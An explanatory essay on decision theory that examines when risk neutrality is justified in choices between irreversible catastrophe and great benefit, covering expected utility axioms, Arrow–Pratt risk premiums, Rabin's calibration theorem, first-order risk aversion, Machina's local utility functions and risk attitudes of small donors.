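# Risk neutrality in decisions between catastrophe and great benefit

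## Expected utility and what it means to be risk neutral

A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by their expected value, which is the average of their possible results, weighted by probability, and ignores how far apart those results lie. The idea belongs to decision theory, the part of philosophy and economics that studies how beliefs and desires bear on choice. Economists mostly apply it to money. For example, a risk-neutral investor values a coin toss for £100 or nothing the same as a certain £50. Risk neutrality becomes more contentious when the possible gain is a great and lasting improvement in human life and the possible loss is an irreversible disaster.

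The launch choice is the simplest form of such a decision. A decision-maker can keep the status quo, S, or launch a venture, such as a new technology, that ends in catastrophe, C, with probability p and in success, G, with probability 1 − p. "Value" here means how good an outcome is, on a scale such as welfare, life-years or lives, before any adjustment for attitudes to risk. Suppose C has value 0, S has value 1 and G has value 10. The expected value of launching is then p × 0 + (1 − p) × 10, or 10(1 − p). This is 5 when the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and falls to 1, equal to the status quo, when the risk is 90%. Someone who goes by expected value alone would therefore launch at any risk below 90%.

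That figure strikes many people as reckless. To see which assumption produces it, one needs a second quantity besides value.

### Utility and the price of certainty

Measured by value, the step from S to G is nine times the step from C to S. A person need not weigh the two steps that way when she gambles. Decision theorists leave room for this by attaching to each outcome x a utility, u(x), and supposing that the person maximises its probability-weighted average. For a gamble that yields x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

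EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Risk* gives an example with money. A lottery has a 20% chance of paying £1000 and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected payoff is £200. Some people would still rather have £100 for sure. Their preference makes sense if, for instance, £0 has utility 0 for them, £100 has utility 1 and £1000 has utility 4. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the utility of 1 from the certain £100.

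Utility in this example rises more and more slowly. The first £100 adds 1 unit, and the next £900 adds 3, or a third of a unit per £100. A function with this shape is concave, and economists use concave utility functions to represent risk aversion. To measure it in money, they use a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. If utility rises evenly between £0 and £100, the lottery's expected utility of 0.8 corresponds to a certainty equivalent of £80. The risk premium is the expected payoff minus the certainty equivalent, here £200 − £80 = £120. This is the amount of expected payoff she would give up to avoid the risk. For a risk-neutral person, whose utility is a straight-line function of money, the certainty equivalent is the full £200 and the risk premium is zero.

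In the launch choice, suppose that utility is the square root of value, so that u(C) = 0, u(S) = 1 and u(G) ≈ 3.16. At an 80% risk of catastrophe, launching has an expected value of 2, twice that of the status quo. But its expected utility is only 0.63, the same as that of a guaranteed value of 0.4. The risk premium is therefore 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and this decision-maker stays with S, which has a utility of 1.

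### The axioms

Why maximise an average of utilities at all, when one could look only at the worst case, or at the likeliest? The standard answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. In plain words, and following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the conditions are these:

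- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third thing.

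A technical assumption goes with them, that only the final probabilities matter and not the number of draws that produce them.

All of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness is demanding because it requires people to compare unlike goods, such as two more people becoming literate and two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end where she began, three pence poorer. Schwarz points out in *Risk* that this simple pump fails if she foresees the whole sequence, because she would stop before the end. But he also constructs a sequence of offers in which a fully informed person with such preferences still loses a penny she could have kept.

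Continuity matters most where catastrophe is possible. In the launch choice, it implies that launching is worthwhile if the risk of C is small enough. Many people reject this kind of trade when the bad outcome is their own death and the good one is a gain of $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. This reply works well against those who say that no ordinary reward justifies any risk to life. It has less force against someone who thinks that the end of humanity differs in kind from one death and would assign it an infinitely low value, because her preferences violate Continuity. Continuity also fails for anyone who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the launch choice, maximin forbids launching at any risk above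 zero, even one in a trillion. John Rawls argued in 1971 that people ignorant of their future place in society would adopt maximin. Quiggin (2002) says in *Expected utility* that this argument rests largely on intuition.

The idea behind independence is that whatever two options have in common should not affect which is better. If a coin toss decides whether the launch choice arises at all, what happens when it doesn't arise should make no difference to which option is better when it does. Independence also has critics, who point to lotteries in which certainty itself seems to matter.

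Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value she maximises. The theorem covers lotteries with known probabilities, but p is not known for an untried technology. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a richer set of axioms yields both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities, so the rule has the same form when p is only a degree of belief.

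### Why everyone is neutral about utility

The utilities in the theorem are derived from a person's preferences between lotteries, not from introspection. Schwarz describes the procedure in his chapter *Preference*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and vary the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If Amsterdam is instead at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because they differ only in their zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational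 Choice* (2022) compares this to Celsius and Fahrenheit describing the same temperatures.

This traveller is necessarily risk neutral about utility. A more cautious traveller would have insisted on a nine-tenths chance of Cardiff, which would have given Bangkok a utility of 0.9. Her utilities already reflect her caution, so she can't have a separate attitude to risk about them. Anyone who obeys the axioms and claims to be risk averse about utility is thinking of some other quantity.

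The axioms alone therefore cannot justify the 90% figure. A person who launches at a risk of 89% and a person who refuses at 1% can both satisfy all of them. The two differ in how their utilities relate to some quantity measured in another way, and there are at least three candidates for that quantity.

### Money, lives and welfare

The familiar argument that utility is concave in money is that the more someone has, the less an extra £100 benefits her. A coin toss between losing everything and doubling her fortune is therefore a bad bet for her, even though it leaves her expected wealth unchanged.

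That reason doesn't apply to lives. The thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first, and someone may well hold that saving 2000 people is exactly twice as good as saving 1000, and assign utilities accordingly. But if everyone alive is at stake, she may care more about the last survivors than about an equal number out of billions, because any later generations depend on them. Her utility is then concave in the number of survivors, for a reason unrelated to diminishing enjoyment.

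Welfare is different again, because a measure of welfare already accounts for the fact that a second million benefits a person less than the first. A utility function that is concave in welfare therefore needs some further justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but will not give up a guaranteed cup without a large inducement. If both maximise expected utility, both have utilities concave in cups of coffee, but only the second drinker is averse to risk in her own enjoyment.

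One person can thus answer the three questions differently. She insures her house at a premium above the expected loss because her utility is concave in money. On a hospital board, she ranks programmes by the expected number of patients they save, so she is risk neutral about lives over that range. She might still refuse to stake all future welfare on a coin toss that would slightly more than double it if she won. These choices are consistent because the three quantities do not vary in proportion to one another over these ranges. Her insurance policy is therefore poor evidence about how she should choose in the launch case.

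The same distinction helps avoid counting diminishing returns twice. Suppose that success means an economy ten times as rich, and that welfare grows with the square root of income. G is then about 3.16 on the welfare scale, and a person who is risk neutral about welfare uses that number without adjusting it. Taking another square root because money has diminishing returns would discount the prize a second time. If the 10 in the launch choice already measures welfare, the diminishing returns to money are no reason to reduce it.

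### The break-even risk

The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe follows from a line of algebra. Launching is exactly as good as the status quo when

p × u(C) + (1 − p) × u(G) = u(S).

Solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p* = [u(G) − u(S)] / [u(G) − u(C)].

On top stands what success would add to the status quo; underneath, the whole distance from catastrophe to success. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, leaves p* where it was, so the arbitrary zero point and unit do no harm. If utility equals value, p* = (10 − 1)/(10 − 0) = 90%. Other curves through the same three values give quite different answers:

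| Relation of utility to value | u(C) | u(S) | u(G) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Square root | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 68% |
| Nearly flat above the status quo | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 9% |

A low break-even risk does not prove that someone is risk averse. If utility equals value and the catastrophe is worth −90 instead of 0, a risk-neutral person has p* = 9/100, again 9%. Two people who disagree about whether to launch may have the same attitude to risk but disagree about how bad the catastrophe is or how good the success is.

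We can also use the formula in reverse. If we set u(C) = 0 and u(G) = 1, it becomes p* = 1 − u(S), so asking a person for her break-even risk measures her utility for the status quo, as in the holiday lottery. We can use the formula to recommend a choice only when the utilities come from another source, such as an argument that they ought to be proportional to welfare.

### Linear in probabilities, linear in outcomes

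Written out for the launch choice, expected utility is

EU = u(G) − p × [u(G) − u(C)].

With the outcomes fixed, this is a straight line in p, whatever the shape of u. In the square-root case each percentage point of risk costs 0.0316 units of utility, whether it takes the risk from 0 to 1% or from 67% to 68%. An expected-utility maximiser must therefore find a cut in the risk from 2% to 1% exactly as valuable as a cut from 1% to zero. (The choices that Maurice Allais made famous, and the risk-weighted rule of the philosopher Lara Buchak, break with the theory at this point.)

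Linearity in outcomes is separate from linearity in probabilities, and a much stronger property. If the value of success rises from 10 to 20 while the risk stays at 50%, the expected utility of launching doubles from 5 to 10 for someone whose utility is a straight-line function of value. For the square-root maximiser, it rises by about 41%, from 1.58 to 2.24. Both are linear in probabilities, as the axioms require, but only the straight-line maximiser is risk neutral in value.

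People confuse maximising expected utility with being risk neutral partly because of the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the orthodox theory as a preference for the option with the "greatest expected desirability or value", and adds that value here means value according to the agent. A reader who misses that qualification, and thinks of lives or welfare, will take the theory to be far more demanding than it is. In its account of Buchak's rule, the encyclopedia calls every expected-utility maximiser "globally neutral", which refers to probabilities, whereas an economist who calls an investor risk neutral is talking about money. "Utility" is ambiguous too. Schwarz recalls in *Risk* that it once stood for something like pleasure, wealth or welfare, and many authors still use it that way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula has the same form as the one Daniel Bernoulli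 proposed in the eighteenth century, but HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that its interpretation differs, since they built it on preferences among lotteries.

Converting the square-root maximiser's expected utility back into value can also mislead. The certainty equivalent of launching is 10(1 − p)², so the first ten percentage points of risk lower it by 1.9 units of value and the last ten by only 0.1. She seems to treat probabilities unequally, but all the curvature comes from u.

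The axioms make expected utility linear in the probability p, which is compatible with every break-even risk in the table. Confusing this with linearity in value matters most in the argument that rational people maximise expected utility, expected utility is linear, and so a rational person accepts a 90% risk of catastrophe for a tenfold gain. To get 90% from the values 0, 1 and 10, one must also show that utility is proportional to value across the whole range from catastrophe to success.

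## Why smooth utility functions look linear for small stakes

One argument for that proportionality uses calculus. A smooth curve looks like a straight line when seen from close enough, and a person whose utility function is a straight line is risk neutral. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function should therefore be almost risk neutral about small gambles, however cautious she is about large ones. This much is correct, and much of the economics of insurance and investment relies on it. Whether it applies to the launch choice depends on whether the stakes there count as small.

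### The premium for a small gamble

Suppose a person has wealth w and faces a gamble z, which is positive if she wins and negative if she loses, and averages zero. If her utility function has a slope u′ and a rate of change of slope u″ at every point, Taylor's theorem lets us write her utility after the gamble as

u(w + z) = u(w) + u′(w)z + ½u″(w)z² + remainder.

Now take the probability-weighted average of both sides. The second term on the right drops out, because the gains and losses in z average zero. The average of z² is the variance of the gamble, σ². If the remainder is negligible,

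EU ≈ u(w) + ½u″(w)σ².

For a concave function u″ is negative, so the gamble costs her ½|u″(w)|σ² units of utility. Handing over a small sure sum π would cost her about π × u′(w). The sum that makes the two costs equal is the risk premium:

π ≈ ½ × A × σ², where A = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The statistician John Pratt published this measure of risk aversion in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt 1964). The economist Kenneth Arrow reached it independently, and A is now called the Arrow–Pratt measure. Dividing by u′ cancels the arbitrary unit of utility, so A describes the person's preferences and not our choice of scale.

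The linear part of utility contributes nothing to the premium. The premium comes entirely from the squared term, so it shrinks with the square of the stakes. Halving every stake in a gamble cuts both the variance and the premium to a quarter, and cutting the stakes to a tenth cuts the premium to a hundredth.

If a favourable gamble is scaled down to a tenth of its size, its expected gain also falls to a tenth, but the amount that risk aversion subtracts from its value falls to about a hundredth. At a small enough scale, the expected gain must therefore exceed that amount. Arrow concluded in the 1960s that a person with smooth utility who can choose how much to stake should take some share of every bet with a positive expected payoff, however risk averse she is.

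Suppose someone has £100,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. We offer her a coin toss that pays £110,000 on heads and costs her £100,000 on tails. She refuses, since tails would leave her with nothing and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No prize on heads, however large, would change her mind. But she would accept any share of the same bet smaller than one eleventh. Her preferred share is one twenty-second, which would win her £5,000 or lose her £4,545.

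### How small is small?

We can use the same person to see where the approximation holds. For log utility A is 1/w, so at a wealth of £100,000 the Arrow–Pratt formula gives a premium for an even bet of the square of the stake divided by £200,000. The exact premium is her current wealth minus the geometric mean of her two possible final wealths, because she finds having that mean for certain as good as taking the bet.

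| Even bet | Approximate premium | Exact premium | Exact premium as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±£1,000 | £5 | £5 | 0.5% |
| ±£10,000 | £500 | £501 | 5% |
| ±£50,000 | £12,500 | £13,400 | 27% |
| ±£99,000 | £49,000 | £85,900 | 87% |

She is close to risk neutral about £1,000 but far from it about £99,000, where even the formula that allows for curvature leaves out more than two-fifths of the premium. The last column illustrates what *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) named size-of-risk aversion, which leads people to pay proportionally more to insure against larger risks.

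The remainder term gives "small" a precise meaning. In its exact form, Taylor's theorem states that for some point ξ between w and w + z,

u(w + z) = u(w) + u′(w)z + ½u″(ξ)z².

The last term is the whole error we make by treating utility as a straight line. Relative to the straight-line estimate, its size is ½|z| × |u″(ξ)|/u′(w). We usually don't know where ξ lies, so to be safe we have to use the largest value of |u″| between the person's current wealth and what she might have after the gamble. A stake is small if the ratio is small even with that value. With logarithmic utility, the ratio for a loss of £1,000 is at most about half a per cent. For a loss of £99,000, ξ could be as low as £1,000, where the utility function curves very sharply, and the ratio could be as high as 4,950. That bound is too loose to be useful. The straight-line estimate of the loss is 0.99 units of utility, while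 the true loss is 4.6.

Stakes are small in this sense when the possible changes are small, not when large changes are unlikely. Suppose the same person runs a 1% risk of losing £99,000. Her expected loss is only £990, and the variance is slightly less than that of the even bet of ±£10,000 in the table. Judging by variance, the premium should be about £490, but it is about £3,500, so she would pay up to £4,500 to remove the risk. Making the disaster rarer does not bring her closer to neutrality. At one in a million she would still pay more than four and a half times the expected loss, because the disaster would still take her to the same distant point on the utility curve.

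### Why the launch choice lies outside the argument

In the launch choice, the status quo has value 1, catastrophe lowers it to 0, and success raises it to 10. Neither change is small compared with S, so the straight-line approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate for either outcome.

Arrow's result does not help either, because it requires a bet that the person can take a fraction of. Nobody can launch a hundredth of a venture that ends in catastrophe for everyone or in success. The decision-maker could use a lottery to launch with a probability of 1%, but C and G would stay as far from S as before. By Independence, she prefers this lottery to keeping S for certain only if she prefers launching outright to keeping S.

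We can give every smooth, increasing utility function slope 1 at the status quo, S, by choosing the unit of utility suitably. Near S, one unit of value is then worth about one unit of utility. Because all these functions share that slope, it cannot help us tell them apart, and it does not justify counting success as nine units of utility gained and catastrophe as one unit lost. The table below shows four functions of value v scaled this way, with utility set to 0 at S. For comparison, it also gives the break-even risk in a miniature launch choice, in which the loss is 0.01 instead of 1 and the gain is 0.09 instead of 9.

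| Utility function | Utility of C | Utility of G | Break-even risk in the miniature | Break-even risk in the launch choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | −1 | 9 | 90.0% | 90% |
| √v | −2 | 4.32 | 89.8% | 68% |
| v/(v + 1) | −2 | 1.64 | 89.6% | 45% |
| log v | −∞ | 2.30 | 89.6% | 0% |

Four people with these utilities would make nearly the same decisions about small stakes all their lives. But in the launch choice, one would accept an 89% risk and another would accept none.

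In the table's units, the value of v/(v + 1) cannot exceed 2, so even an infinitely good success would raise the break-even risk only to 50%. The zero in the last row depends on assuming that catastrophe has a value of exactly zero. If C is worth 0.01, the log maximiser's break-even risk rises to a third, while the figure for v/(v + 1) barely changes. Anyone who uses log utility here must therefore specify carefully what would be left after the catastrophe.

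Measuring both the slope and the curvature at S would still not be enough to determine the answer. The last two functions in the table have the same slope and curvature at S (A = 1), yet one gives 45% and the other zero. Their curvatures differ at lower values. At a value of 0.1, A is about 1.8 for v/(v + 1) and 10 for the logarithm.

Pratt's title also refers to risk aversion "in the large", and he proved a result that covers large gambles. If A is higher for one person than for another at every level of wealth, the first person will pay a higher premium to avoid any risk, whatever its size. To apply this theorem to the launch choice, we would need to know A all the way from C to G, but decisions about small stakes reveal it only near S. The local argument still applies to an actor whose choices could change the total value in the world only slightly, but a launch that decides between C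 and G could change it greatly.

### Rabin's theorem

A person's choices about small gambles sometimes constrain her choices about large ones. Matthew Rabin proved one such result in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). If a person with concave utility of wealth would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down every coin toss in which she could lose $1,000, even if the prize is infinite.

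The proof takes little more than arithmetic. Let r be the utility she would lose along with $100. Since she refuses the bet, gaining $110 is worth at most r to her. Now imagine that she is $110 richer. She refuses again, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, and with concave utility the upper part is worth at most 100/110 of the whole. The second $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of r. By the same reasoning each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before, and the sum

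r + (10/11)r + (10/11)²r + …

never exceeds 11r. No prize can be worth more to her than that.

Losing the first $100 lowers her utility by r, and losing the second lowers it by at least as much. She would still refuse the small bet if she were $200 poorer, so losing a third $100 must lower her utility by at least as much as gaining $110 would raise it. Those $110 are worth at least as much per dollar as the first $100 she lost, so the third $100 is worth at least 1.1r, as is the fourth. The fifth and sixth are worth at least 1.21r each. If the pattern continues, a loss of $1,000 lowers her utility by at least 12.2r. This is more than 11r, so she refuses the larger bet.

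The argument doesn't need her to refuse at every level of wealth. Suppose that she refuses only when her wealth is between $800 below its present level and about $11,000 above it, and that her utility is still concave, in whatever way, beyond that range. By the same arithmetic, she would turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1.6 million.

Hardly anyone would defend that choice. An expected-utility maximiser who chooses sensibly when thousands of dollars are at stake therefore can't routinely refuse the $100/$110 bet. A person with log utility, for example, refuses it only if her total wealth is below $1,100, in which case $100 is a large part of what she has.

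The theorem shows that an expected utility maximizer who is averse to small risks across a range of wealth must be extremely averse to large ones. It gives no reason to be neutral about large stakes. An argument for launching at a risk of 89% would need a different claim, that near-neutrality about small bets leads to near-neutrality about large ones. Log utility is a counterexample to that claim, since someone with log utility accepts the $100/$110 bet but refuses any risk of an outcome worth zero.

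There is a separate dispute over whether Rabin's result discredits expected utility as an account of how people behave. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem comes from applying utility to total wealth and doesn't arise for utility of income. Rabin's proof combines a person's refusals of the bet at different levels of wealth to infer the shape of a single utility curve. If utility applies to the gain or loss itself, each refusal shows only that losing $100 hurts at least as much as gaining $110 helps, so the refusals can't be combined in this way. But a person may then value the same final wealth differently depending on where she started.

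Giving up expected utility is a less certain way to avoid Rabin's argument, because Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to quite general theories without it. None of these positions implies that a person who is neutral about small stakes must be neutral about C and G, which is the premise missing in the launch choice.

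### Preferences with a kink

The argument so far assumes that utility is smooth at the person's current wealth. If it instead has a corner there, so that each pound lost counts twice as much as each pound gained, an even bet of ±£1,000 has a premium of £250, compared with £5 under log utility. For ±£10, the premium is £2.50, compared with a twentieth of a penny. The premium stays at a quarter of the stake however small the stake is, because a corner, unlike a smooth curve, doesn't look straighter over a smaller range.

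Segal and Spivak (1990), in *First order versus second order risk aversion*, introduced the terms for this contrast. The premium for a small gamble is proportional to its variance under second-order risk aversion, as in the Arrow–Pratt formula, and to its standard deviation under first-order risk aversion. Arrow's result fails under first-order risk aversion. The person just described refuses to risk £100 for £110 and also £1 for £1.10.

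Epstein and Zin (1990), in *‘First-order’ risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle*, point out that expected utility leaves little room for aversion to small bets. An increasing, concave utility function can have kinks only at a countable number of points. If a person's wealth is at one of them, a small pay rise will generally move her to a point where the function is smooth, and she should become nearly neutral about small bets. Aversion to small bets at every level of wealth requires a different kind of preference, such as one that gives the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probability. For example, if she gives the worse side of every coin toss a weight of 0.6, she would pay a fifth of the stake to avoid an even bet, whatever the stake and whatever her wealth.

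Some evidence suggests that people behave this way, though it is not conclusive. Epstein and Zin cite a claim by the economist Karl Borch that people buy full insurance at a price above the expected loss, even when a slightly cheaper policy with a small deductible is available. This behavior fits first-order risk aversion and conflicts with the smooth theory. Epstein and Zin also mention that investors spread their money less widely than the smooth theory predicts, but concede that transaction costs could explain this.

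Epstein and Zin tested first-order risk aversion on the American stock market, where shares returned nearly 7% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while debt returned 0.8%. The standard model with smooth utility cannot easily explain this gap because it ties the premium on shares to the variance of consumption growth. Consumption grows steadily, so that variance is tiny. A standard deviation of 4%, for instance, means a variance of only 0.16%. With first-order risk aversion, Epstein and Zin obtained a premium of 1.6% and a risk-free return of about 2.6%. This premium improves on the standard model's but covers only about a quarter of the gap.

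A kink at the status quo has little effect on the launch choice. If losses count double and utility is otherwise a straight line, C has utility −2 and G has utility 9, so the break-even risk is 9/11, or 82%, in both the launch and the miniature version. Someone with this utility function is more cautious than the log maximiser about small bets but much bolder about the launch.

### Machina's local utility functions

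The Taylor argument assumes expected utility and approximates the utility of outcomes. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), the economist Mark Machina applied the same calculus to preferences over probability distributions. Experiments had shown that people systematically violate the independence axiom, and Machina asked how much of expected utility theory would still hold without it. He kept Completeness and Transitivity but replaced Independence with the assumption that preferences are smooth, meaning that a slight change in the probabilities never abruptly changes how a person trades one probability off against another.

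Let F₀ be the distribution of outcomes that she faces now, F another one close to it, and V the function that represents her ranking of distributions. In Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, the result takes this form:

V(F) − V(F₀) = ∫U(x; F₀)[dF(x) − dF₀(x)] + o(‖F − F₀‖).

The integral is the change in the expected value of U(x; F₀), which Machina calls the local utility function at F₀. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than ‖F − F₀‖, the distance between the two distributions. For a slight enough change, the integral outweighs the error, so she ranks such changes just as an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function U(x; F₀) would. Her local utility function may be different at other distributions. If it is the same at all of them, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

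A simple rule makes this concrete. Suppose someone scores each gamble by its expected value minus one twentieth of its variance. This rule violates Independence, but it is smooth, and at a distribution with mean μ its local utility function is

U(x; F₀) = x − 0.05x² + 0.1μx.

If she has S for certain, μ is 1, and the formula gives C, S and G local utilities of 0, 1.05 and 6. She will exchange a small part of her probability of S for an equal probability of the launch gamble if the gamble's risk of catastrophe is below 82.5%. If she is instead almost certain of G and has only a small probability of S, her local utilities are 0, 1.95 and 15, and she will make the same exchange at a risk of up to 87%. Independence would require the same threshold in both situations. If she starts from S and must either launch with certainty or not launch at all, we have to apply her rule directly, and her break-even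 risk is 82.9%.

Machina's theorem is local in a different sense from the Taylor argument. Two distributions can be close because every outcome changes only slightly, or because a small amount of probability shifts to a very different outcome. Machina's theorem covers a small added probability of an enormous disaster, but approximating utility by its tangent does not.

But the theorem makes preferences locally linear only in probabilities, not in outcomes. The local utility function can still have any amount of curvature between C and G. Both sets of local utilities in the example come from concave curves, which is why neither break-even risk reaches 90%. Machina proved that the local utility function at a given distribution is concave exactly when the person is averse, near that distribution, to changes that spread the outcomes without altering their average. If all her local utility functions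 are concave, she is averse to every such spread, large or small. An expected-utility maximiser with the utility function v/(v + 1) satisfies Machina's assumption, has that function as her local utility function at every distribution, and accepts no risk of C above 45%.

Smoothness is also a substantial assumption about behaviour. Safra and Segal's *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption* showed that it implies second-order risk aversion, so that people buy full insurance only if the insurer adds no marginal charge. Segal and Spivak's *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (1996) found that first-order risk aversion amounts to a certain kind of corner in some of the local utility functions. Anyone who thinks people are right to be averse to risk at every scale and from every starting point has a reason to reject Machina's assumption.

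The theorem also does not imply that the Independence axiom holds exactly for small changes. Ke and Zhao (2023), in *From Local Utility to Neural Networks*, note that if the axiom held exactly within some neighbourhood of every lottery, it would hold everywhere. So for a person who violates it, local expected utility can only be an approximation, which improves as the change gets smaller.

A result by Quiggin and Chambers (2003) seems to offer the risk neutrality that Machina's theorem lacks. *Local Utility Functions and Local Probability Transformations* shows that, under suitable conditions, a risk-neutral rule approximates a person's preferences locally if we replace the actual probabilities with transformed ones. Suppose that someone with log utility faces a coin toss that will leave her with a value of either 1 or 10. A tiny gain is worth ten times as much to her if she ends up with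 1 as it is if she ends up with 10. She will therefore judge small changes to the two outcomes as a risk-neutral person would who believed that the chance of ending up with 1 was 10/11 rather than 1/2. The higher probability of the worse outcome now represents the caution that her utility function represented before.

Even with Machina's theorem, a break-even risk of 90% requires the local utility function at the status quo to be linear in value from C to G. This is also true if the small changes are to the weights of quantum branches.

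## Whether one small actor should be risk neutral

Few people will ever choose alone between C and G. Most people who want to do good give money, do research or vote, and each of them adds a tiny part of the whole. This suggests an argument that such a person should be risk neutral, even if the world as a whole should not gamble. It has four premises:

- What matters is the total, W, that everyone together devotes to a cause, and not which part of it comes from her.
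- Her own contribution, x, is tiny compared with W.
- The good that the total does, u(W), is a smooth function of W.
- Everyone else contributes the same amount whether her own venture succeeds or fails.

u(W + x) is almost exactly u(W) + u′(W)x over such a short stretch of the curve. If the slope u′(W) is fixed, a small actor should rank her options by the expected value of x. Suppose a cause has £100 million and the good it does grows with the logarithm of its budget. A donor to it should accept a coin toss between losing £10,000 of her donation and adding £10,002 to it. She would be foolish to accept the same coin toss if the £10,000 were her own living expenses.

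Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, accepts risk neutrality for donors to large charities that can easily expand. He argues that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times better about it. Such a donor can take a riskier career than other people would, if it pays more on average. She should also give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, because splitting her donation lowers the expected good unless two charities are exactly tied. His example is Vegan Outreach, which then had a budget of about $1 million. He thought a few hundred thousand dollars more would have roughly linear returns, although the group would gradually run out of good schools for its leaflets.

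For small start-up charities he recommends the opposite, because the first funding determines whether the project exists and the first employees may be much better than any later ones. Suppose two altruists each plan to join a company that has a 3% chance of success and would pay each of them $10 million if it succeeded. Their expected joint earnings are $600,000 whether they join the same company or different ones. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 3% if they join the same company and 5.9% if they join two unrelated ones. If their cause can make little use of a second $10 million, they should join unrelated companies.

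Whether an actor is small therefore depends on what she is compared with. A donor with a negligible share of the world's philanthropy may supply half the budget of an obscure project. She can reduce the diminishing returns by moving to the next-best project when the best one has enough money, but she has to find that next project first. Tomasik guesses that, for this reason, he could do only 300 to 500 times as much good with $1 billion as with $1 million.

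### When donors share the same luck

The fourth premise is the weakest. Tomasik credits Paul Christiano with observing that giving rises and falls with general wealth, so charities have plenty of money when markets do well and too little when markets do badly. He cites the book *Lifecycle Investing*, which reports that donations to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–2009 while the stock market fell by 38%. A donor who keeps her money in shares will therefore tend to lose it at the same time as other donors lose theirs.

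In Tomasik's example, a charity prevents one unit of suffering with each dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units with each dollar after that. Its budget is $110 million in good times and $90 million after a crash. No single donor can move the budget across the $100 million threshold, but each dollar she gives does more good after the crash.

To include this effect, we let W vary from one possible world to another. A small project x then raises expected utility by about E[u′(W)x], where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Hence

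E[u′(W)x] = E[u′(W)] × E[x] + Cov(u′(W), x).

A risk-neutral donor considers only the first term. The second term is larger for projects that pay off in worlds where an extra pound does more good.

Suppose that W is either 100 (the rich world) or 50 (the poor world) with equal probability, and that utility is logarithmic. The slope of utility is 1/W, so an extra unit is worth 0.01 in the rich world and 0.02 in the poor one. The boom project pays 1 only in the rich world, the slump project pays 0.8 only in the poor world, and a third project pays 1 or nothing on a coin toss independent of W.

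| Project | Expected payoff | First term | Covariance | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.5 | 0.0075 | −0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Unrelated coin | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Slump | 0.4 | 0.0060 | +0.0020 | 0.0080 |

The slump project has the lowest expected payoff but does the most good. Shrinking all three projects to a thousandth of their size would not change their ranking, because both terms are proportional to x. Because the donor is small, she has no reason to avoid the coin toss, which is as good for her as a certain 0.5, but she still has a reason to avoid the boom project.

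A donor who cares about her influence, measured by her share of the world's wealth, reaches the same ranking by a different route. Her share is x/W, so a pound counts for 1/W, which is the slope of logarithmic utility. She is neutral about her share of wealth and still prefers the slump project. (Influence may have diminishing returns of its own, since people with different aims can trade, and the most profitable trades come first.)

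The small-share argument fails most clearly when everyone follows it. Imagine a million donors with £100 each who can all bet on the same coin toss, which triples their money on heads and loses it all on tails. Each is responsible for only a millionth of the fund, so by this argument each stakes everything. If the coin lands tails, the cause has nothing left. To avoid this, a small donor should work out what mixture of risky and safe assets would be best for the whole group, and move the actual mixture towards it. If the others are too cautious, she should put all her money into risky assets, and if they are too bold, into safe ones. If they already have the right mixture, a small move in either direction makes almost no difference.

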